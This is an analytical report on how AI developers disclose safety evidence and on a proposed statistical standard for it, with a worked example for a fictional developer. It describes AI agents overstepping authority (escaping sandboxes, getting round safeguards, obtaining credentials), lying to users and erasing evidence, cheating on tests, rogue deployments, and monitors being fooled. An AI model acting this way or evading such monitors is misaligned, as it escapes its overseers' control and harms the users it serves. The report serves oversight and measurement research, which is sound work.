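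The index gives credit for disclosing data sources, computing power and patterns of use as well as safety tests, so a company could earn most of the 100 points with thin reporting on dangerous abilities. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies that sell to other businesses got about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they build their models. Business customers can demand that information before they sign a contract, which may explain IBM's score better than concern about catastrophe does.

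The edition is now a year old, and the models it scored (Claude 4, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3) have each had several successors since. One author, Kevin Klyman, joined Google in October 2025. According to a note on the first page, the team had finalized every score by then, and a colleague independently reviewed Klyman's earlier work.

### A risk report with no league table

METR discloses less when the evidence belongs to someone else. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission.

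Each company gave METR access to the most capable internal models it had between 16 February and 16 March, including their unedited written reasoning, and private information on how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public version after the companies approved which non-public facts it could include. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made only minor edits and additions in response.

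The public version sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against attempts to find it and shut it down. It expected such deployments to become much more robust in the following months.

METR's assessment has an advantage over a system card because it covers a company over a fixed period, regardless of what the company launches. It therefore includes models used only inside the company, and its timing doesn't depend on product releases. METR tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026. This approach is close to how a statistical agency works, and none of the developers' documents in the table follows it.

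The conclusion, however, applies to four companies at once, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. Suppose that three companies monitored 95% of their agents' actions and the fourth monitored 40%. The fourth company's customers would learn nothing useful from a statement that monitoring was "generally high", even if it described the group fairly. Readers know which four companies finished, but because companies had the right to leave silently, readers cannot tell whether a fifth began and withdrew when it saw its private report.

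METR's redaction statement has a similar limit, because it mentions only the removals that METR itself judged important to its conclusions.

By contrast, NHS England publishes a ratio of actual to expected deaths for every general hospital trust in England. It divides the number of patients who died in hospital or within 30 days of discharge by the number expected from the patients' ages and illnesses, using the same definition and formula for every trust. No trust can drop out because its ratio is bad, and each is listed by name with its actual and expected deaths.

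NHS England nevertheless warns against using the ratios to rank trusts, because many of the differences are due to chance or to patients' conditions that the formula doesn't capture. It groups trusts into higher than expected, as expected and lower than expected. METR may have had the same justified worry about ranking four companies on judgements it couldn't measure precisely. But a publisher can discourage a league table and still name every unit, as NHS England does.

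METR's terms can be defended on the grounds that they got four competitors to take part. Unlike hospitals, which must report their deaths, any of these companies could have refused. METR also negotiated more freedom over the final text than it had in some earlier work, when companies had to approve its reports. METR said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and it wants clearer standards next time for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

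### Does a longer document disclose more?

Some models are released with only a short safety report, or none at all. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* reported in 2025 that OpenAI was not publishing a safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Experts also criticised the short model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4. A few pages cannot fit the methods and results of a serious set of tests for dangerous capabilities, so very short cards limit what a reader can learn.

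Page count is a much weaker guide to disclosure among long system cards than among short ones. The Fable 5 card of June 2026 had 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, while the Fable 5.1 card, published 12 weeks later, had about 210. Anthropic did not necessarily disclose a third less, because it could describe many results as changes from an earlier model, and it left the full argument about misalignment to its August Risk Report.

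Not all the pages are about safety. Going by its contents list, the Fable 5.1 card has 31 pages on catastrophic risks under the company's safety framework and 49 on alignment. It also has 27 on the model's welfare and 40 on general abilities, such as office work and multilingual questions. A reader comparing the card with a safety report that omits welfare and general abilities would first need to subtract about a third of the card's pages.

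Google divides its material differently, with full results in safety reports and summaries in model cards, as Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* explains. Counting only the model card's pages would make Google look far less open than it is, while including the safety report would count some results twice.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on cards and reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, offers a better test of a disclosure than its length. The test is whether an outsider can trace the steps from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk. Detail at one step doesn't make up for a gap at the next. The biology exercise for Mythos 5.2 has such a gap between its results and the verdict on the threshold, and more results wouldn't close it.

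## What would a publication standard for AI safety indicators require, and what would it cost?

A reader can trace a safety claim back to its evidence only if the publisher sets out every step. No rule yet requires publishers to do this in a common format, though several groups have proposed what they should disclose.

### Three existing proposals

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* concerns the danger that people lose control of AI systems, particularly the ones developers use internally. METR thinks the public needs more evidence on three topics:

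- alignment, including what a developer's internal incidents reveal and whether training may have suppressed signs of worse misalignment
- control, or whether internal agents could get away with serious harm
- how much AI automation is speeding up the developer's own research

METR offers to work with developers to produce and publish this evidence. For misalignment, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising than assessing one model at its launch.

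Partnership on AI is a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups. Its draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (July 2026) is mainly about what investors and other stakeholders should find in company reports. The draft has four parts: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. Its central test is materiality, which means a company should disclose whatever could reasonably be expected to influence its readers' decisions and leave out the rest, because long disclosures can bury the important parts.

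Under the draft, a company reports the metrics it already uses, so two developers could both follow it and publish figures that nobody can compare. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) goes further and asks for uniform methods from year to year, standard formats across companies and a predictable schedule. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, and Allison-Hope is a consultant to it.) They also point out that investors, governments and AI researchers make different decisions, so one document can't serve them all.

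Cotra thinks the current talk of verifying and auditing is premature because so few claims are precise enough to verify, and that the greatest need is for more and better evidence, from developers and from outside investigators who work like scientists. If investigators publish that evidence, companies can copy each other's safety methods, scientists with no stake in the industry can join the debate about standards, and anyone can judge whether an evaluator did a good job. Even Cotra's own example, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, involved compromises, as it included an appendix on methods but not the investigators' prompts or code.

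Cotra's argument is a reason to make developers publish definitions, counts and records, which are evidence, rather than have them certify that a risk is "low" and have auditors countersign. But checking forms and running new investigations still compete for the same evaluators' time.

### A standard in three tiers

The standard below combines the statistical practices described so far. No organisation has proposed or adopted it in this form. It sorts information by who may see it.

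| Who sees it | Requirement | Statistical practice | AI problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Definition, parts and weights | Weights in a price index | Totals that move because the mix of use changed |
| Everyone | Counts, denominator and margin of error | Survey error | "0%" without the number of attempts |
| Everyone | Exact model, settings and safeguards | Metadata file | Two versions under one name |
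| Everyone | Old figures and a dated log of changes | Vintages and revision tables | Silent corrections |
| Everyone | Old and new method side by side, once | Parallel run | Changed tests and thresholds |
| Everyone | List of withheld items, with reasons and dates | The "D" in US economic tables | Omissions that look like tests never run |
| Everyone | Who ran, paid for and could edit the work | Early-access list | Reports with several hands in them |
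| Everyone | Date of the next release | Release calendar | Timing set by product launches |
| Accredited researchers | Results for each item, and sampled transcripts | Secure research centre | Scores nobody else can recompute |
| Accredited researchers | Automatic log of every test run | Inspectors' list of reported crimes | Best-of-many selection |
| Authorities only | Hazardous details and open security flaws | Confidential business returns | Facts too dangerous to share widely |
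| Authorities only | Full incident reports, with a power to demand records | Eurostat's inspections in Greece | Investigations that need the company's consent |

Each item belongs in the most open tier that is safe for it, and the public list of withheld items still includes anything in a closed tier. Large developers would also have to report a short list of compulsory indicators, because a developer could otherwise avoid the standard by publishing no figures.

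For the middle tier, a body independent of the developers would accredit researchers, along the lines of the Five Safes, and settle disputes over redactions. A developer could object to a researcher's text only on three written grounds (privacy, hazard and trade secrets), not because the text was embarrassing. An objection based on a trade secret would need an expiry date.

The last tier depends on authorities that can use what they receive. OpenAI has already used the EU's incident reporting requirement, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, while the United States has no federal equivalent. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams argue that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face incident. As far as they know, everyone who examined OpenAI's part in it did so with OpenAI's consent. They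 want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in outside specialists.

### A sample release

Suppose a fictional developer, Northfield, has to report how often its agents do something seriously unauthorised. Its release for one quarter might read as follows.

*Headline:* In July to September 2026, 18 agent sessions per million included a serious unauthorised action (95% interval: 16 to 20). This figure is preliminary.

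An event meets the definition if the agent knowingly went beyond what the user had authorised and, in doing so, entered or changed somebody else's system, got round a safeguard, or obtained credentials, money or computing power. Honest mistakes don't count.

The *denominator* is all 50 million agent sessions, including those of Northfield's own staff. A session runs from an instruction until the agent stops. Safety tests appear in a separate table.

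An automated monitor scans every session and flags suspicious ones. Staff read a random sample of 8,000 flagged sessions. They also planted 200 known violations among the sessions to find out how many the monitor misses. It caught 160, or 80%.

*Breakdown:*

| Type of use | Sessions | Flagged | Read | Serious | Estimated rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, attended | 40 million | 8,000 | 2,000 | 50 | 6.25 |
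| Customers, unattended | 8 million | 8,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 62.5 |
| Northfield staff | 2 million | 2,000 | 2,000 | 120 | 75 |
| **All** | 50 million | 18,000 | 8,000 | 370 | **18** |

This estimate is likely too low, because the planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones. If the monitor catches only half of the real violations, the rate is about 29 per million.

Northfield has revised the rate for April to June from 15.1 to 17.0. It had assumed that the monitor caught 90% of violations, but the planted cases suggest 80%. The old figure remains in the archive.

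Transcripts are withheld to protect customers' privacy, but accredited researchers can see redacted copies. The monitor's rules are withheld for security until Northfield replaces the monitor, though the regulator has them. Data on staff use by project are withheld for commercial reasons until November 2028.

Northfield's safety staff did the work. An outside evaluator regraded 500 randomly chosen transcripts and agreed with the original grade on 94% of them. Northfield could not edit the evaluator's statement.

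*Next release:* Tuesday 9 February 2027, 9.30 a.m., with final figures for this quarter.

To get the headline, let $F_k$ be the number of flagged sessions for one type of use, $n_k$ the number that staff read, and $x_k$ the number of those that were serious. With $N$ sessions in total and a monitor that catches a share $c$ of violations, the estimated rate is

$$R=\frac{1}{cN}\sum_k F_k\,\frac{x_k}{n_k}$$

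The sum is $200+400+120=720$ detected cases. Dividing by 0.8 gives 900, or 18 per million sessions.

The interval has two main sources. Staff read only some of the flagged sessions, which gives the 720 a standard error of 31, or 4.3%. The 80% catch rate comes from just 200 planted cases, so it has a standard error of 2.8 points, which is 3.5% of its value. Together they give

$$\sqrt{4.3^2+3.5^2}\approx5.5\%$$

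which is 1.0 per million, and the 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side.

The new quarter's rate of 18 is 19% above the original figure of 15.1 but only 6% above the revised 17.0, and a 6% rise is within sampling error. Even that small rise seems to come from a change in how customers used the agents, not from the agents themselves. The previous quarter had 45 million sessions: 37 million attended, 6.5 million unattended and 1.5 million by staff. With that mix, the new quarter's rate would have been 16.7, slightly below the revised 17.0.

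Northfield's definition adapts the "overreach" scale in METR's *Progress Report*. That scale covers actions such as breaking out of a sandbox (a closed test environment) or using an exploit to reach the internet. METR scores deceptiveness on a second scale, for agents that lie to users or erase evidence. Northfield should also score deceptiveness separately, in a supplementary table, because an agent that oversteps openly is much easier to stop than one that hides it.

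Few real figures of this kind exist. secureainow reports in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* that METR documented 44 incidents of overreach, deception or both in its spring study of four companies. METR collected them from system cards, private reports and its own tests, so there is no common number of sessions from which to calculate an overall rate. It could calculate a rate only for tests, where 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating.

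The catch rate would be the hardest entry to get right. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately. Some of Northfield's planted cases should therefore involve an agent trying to evade the monitor.

### What it would cost

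Most of the cost is staff. The estimate below is for one large developer and assumes $300,000 a year for each full-time specialist, including overheads.

| Item | Basis | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | 8,000 a quarter at 15 minutes each, or 4.7 staff | $1.4 million |
| Statistics and documentation | Five staff | $1.5 million |
| Secure access for researchers | Five staff for security, training and output checks | $1.5 million |
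| Two outside assessments | 0.53 person-years each | $0.3 million |
| Test runs | Ten models, 1,824 runs each, at $50 a run | $0.9 million |
| **Total** | | **$5.6 million** |

The estimate assumes outside assessments the size of METR's autumn work at Anthropic, which Bot Mutiny puts at two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. The number of runs is based on METR's 228 tasks, with eight attempts at each. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a research project led from Princeton, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs in 2025, or about $1.84 each. Tasks that take an agent many hours cost far more, so the estimate allows $50 per run. The staff numbers for documentation and secure access are guesses, and the total could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

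Still, $5.6 million is about 1% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading companies. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest at least $400 million a year in embedded evaluation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which covers the entire economy, costs taxpayers roughly $700 million a year.

Some useful checks are cheap. METR's *Updates* reports that one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. At the rate assumed above, those six person-weeks would cost about $35,000.

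Comparisons with human experts are more expensive. One of METR's task collections drew on 563 attempts by skilled people, which took more than 1,500 hours in total. At $100 an hour, that time would cost over $150,000, though an evaluator can use the results for many models.

Finding the people is harder than finding the money. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments, which can cover several years. But its work at Anthropic occupied about 7% of its staff of 35 for eleven weeks, and doing the same at four companies at once would take more than a quarter of them. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced". They are struggling to build benchmarks fast enough, answer developers' safety claims, and run all the evaluations that companies and governments request. Shared tools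 help a little. METR has open-sourced Hawk, its platform for running large-scale tests, and at least one government unit uses it.

Secure access also makes the evaluator a target. METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator holding several developers' secrets would need much better security than a typical research non-profit, and the budget should allow for that.

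### Small developers

A start-up with twelve employees can't produce a quarterly release that takes fifteen people. Partnership on AI's draft lets disclosures vary with a company's size and exposure to AI. The proposed FRONTIER Act in the US Congress would tier duties by developer size, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

In many business surveys, statistical agencies include every large firm but only a sample of small ones, which they rotate so that no small firm has to respond indefinitely. A small AI developer could likewise publish a short description of each safety test it runs and report in more detail only when selected for the sample. American agencies must also estimate how long each form takes to complete and print that estimate on the form. For a checklist like STREAM, with about 20 applicable criteria at half an hour each, documenting one test would take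 roughly ten hours.

A company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are, though. A small company can take a powerful model whose weights are public, remove its safeguards and sell the result. The exemption should therefore lapse for any company whose model scores high on tests of dangerous abilities.

### What happens when measurement runs short

The Labour Force Survey, the source of Britain's unemployment rate, shows how a good series can deteriorate when its resources don't keep up. About half of sampled households took part in the early 2010s, but only 17% did in July to September 2023. The Office for National Statistics had stopped interviewing people at home during the pandemic, and in July 2023 it ended a temporary increase in the sample while preparing a replacement survey. That October it suspended the survey's main estimates and used tax and benefit records to fill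 the gap. Although the survey is more than 50 years old, its estimates were labelled "official statistics in development" when they returned in February 2024.

A low response rate does more than widen the margin of error. If a share $r$ of households responds, the bias before any correction is

$$\text{bias}=(1-r)\times(\text{rate among respondents}-\text{rate among the rest})$$

Suppose employment is 2 percentage points lower among people who respond to the survey than among those who don't. The survey then understates employment by 1 point if half of people respond, and by 1.7 points, or roughly 700,000 people of working age, if 17% do. Weighting the answers removes some of this error, but only as far as the agency knows how the two groups differ. In late 2024, the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, estimated that the survey might have missed nearly a million workers. The Bank of England,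 which sets interest rates partly based on the state of the labour market, had to rely on other sources.

The Office for National Statistics had hoped to switch to the replacement in 2024, but by mid-2025 the date had slipped by at least two years. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the UK Statistical System 2025* (2025) calls the long-standing problem of household response rates "critical", and reports that some producers are cutting existing statistics to free resources for new priorities.

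An overworked AI safety team would produce the same kind of bias. If Northfield's reviewers ran out of time and skipped the longest transcripts, they would miss the sessions in which an agent had the most opportunity to overstep. The release should therefore include the number of sampled transcripts that staff read. Evaluators busy building harder tests also need money set aside to run the old tests alongside the new ones for a while.

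### Is the field too young to standardise?

A standard that fixed today's tests would be out of date before most developers complied with it. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest capability update, which has "getting harder to measure" in its title, only ten months after the previous overhaul of METR's tasks.

Paul Atkins, who chairs the US Securities and Exchange Commission, made a broader version of this objection in December 2025, when he said that the SEC should resist adopting prescriptive disclosure requirements for every new development. The D&O Diary (2025) reports that Atkins thought existing principles-based rules were enough to tell investors how AI affects companies. That may be right for investors, who need to know what could affect the share price, but the people most at risk from a dangerous model may own no shares.

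The three-tier standard mostly avoids the problem because it specifies how publishers describe a figure but not which test they use. The advice to state the number of attempts will still be good when every current benchmark is obsolete. Economists also set a standard before they all agreed. The UN published its first system of national accounts in 1953, and countries have argued about it and revised it ever since.

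For some questions, though, the objection is sound. If a standard required developers to report the probability of losing control of an AI system, every developer would supply a number, but the numbers would mean little. In its review of the February Risk Report, METR (2026) cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to surveys about AI and productivity. For these questions, it would be better to require the evidence, in any form, and let readers draw their own conclusions, which is close to Cotra's position.

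### Would disclosure discourage looking for problems?

Like recorded crime, the count of violations rises when a developer searches harder. Suppose a rival has the same true rate as Northfield, 18 per million, but its monitor catches only 40% of violations. If both publish only what they detect, the rival reports 7.2 per million and Northfield reports 14.4. The rival then looks twice as safe because its monitoring is worse, so Northfield's managers have a reason to spend less on monitoring.

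Requiring a measured catch rate removes that advantage. The rival has to divide 7.2 by its 40% catch rate, which gives 18. Its margin of error would also be wider, because a 40% catch rate measured on 200 planted cases is less precise in relative terms than an 80% one. The rule works only if outsiders help plant the cases, since a developer could otherwise plant obvious ones and report a high catch rate.

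Penalties are a harder problem because an AI regulator that receives incident reports may also have the power to issue fines, whereas statistical agencies can promise firms that their answers will never be used against them. American aviation separates collecting reports from issuing penalties. Since 1976, pilots and other staff have sent confidential safety reports to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports with the aviation regulator. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, though accidents and crimes are excluded. AI legislation could give similar protection to a developer that reports its own near misses, while still penalizing concealment.

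Voluntary schemes have a related weakness. Companies could leave METR's spring pilot silently, which probably made it easier for them to join. But compulsory publication might make developers more guarded with visiting evaluators, which is a reason to write researchers' access into the rules instead of leaving it to goodwill.

### Would rivals learn too much?

Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment because it worried about speeding up its rivals. That worry is reasonable for training methods and forecasts of unreleased models, but it has little bearing on most of what the first tier requires. Knowing that 18 sessions in a million went wrong, or that the interval runs from 16 to 20, would not help a competitor build a better model. Rivals could learn something about Northfield's business from its session volumes, but Northfield could round them heavily or publish them a year late.

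Cotra argues that helping competitors is a reason to publish safety details, because the public gains if a rival copies a better monitor. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents. Researchers at AI companies already study other developers' system cards and risk reports for ideas on alignment training and monitoring, but seldom find enough detail in them.

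The difficult cases are methods that improve both safety and capability. For example, a technique that stops an agent from cheating on long tasks makes it safer and probably more capable. Publishing it would help every developer move faster as well as more safely. A developer shouldn't decide alone which effect is larger, since it profits from secrecy either way. Under the three-tier standard, accredited researchers would see the technique, the independent body would rule on the redaction, and the public list would show that something was withheld and when the developer had to release it.
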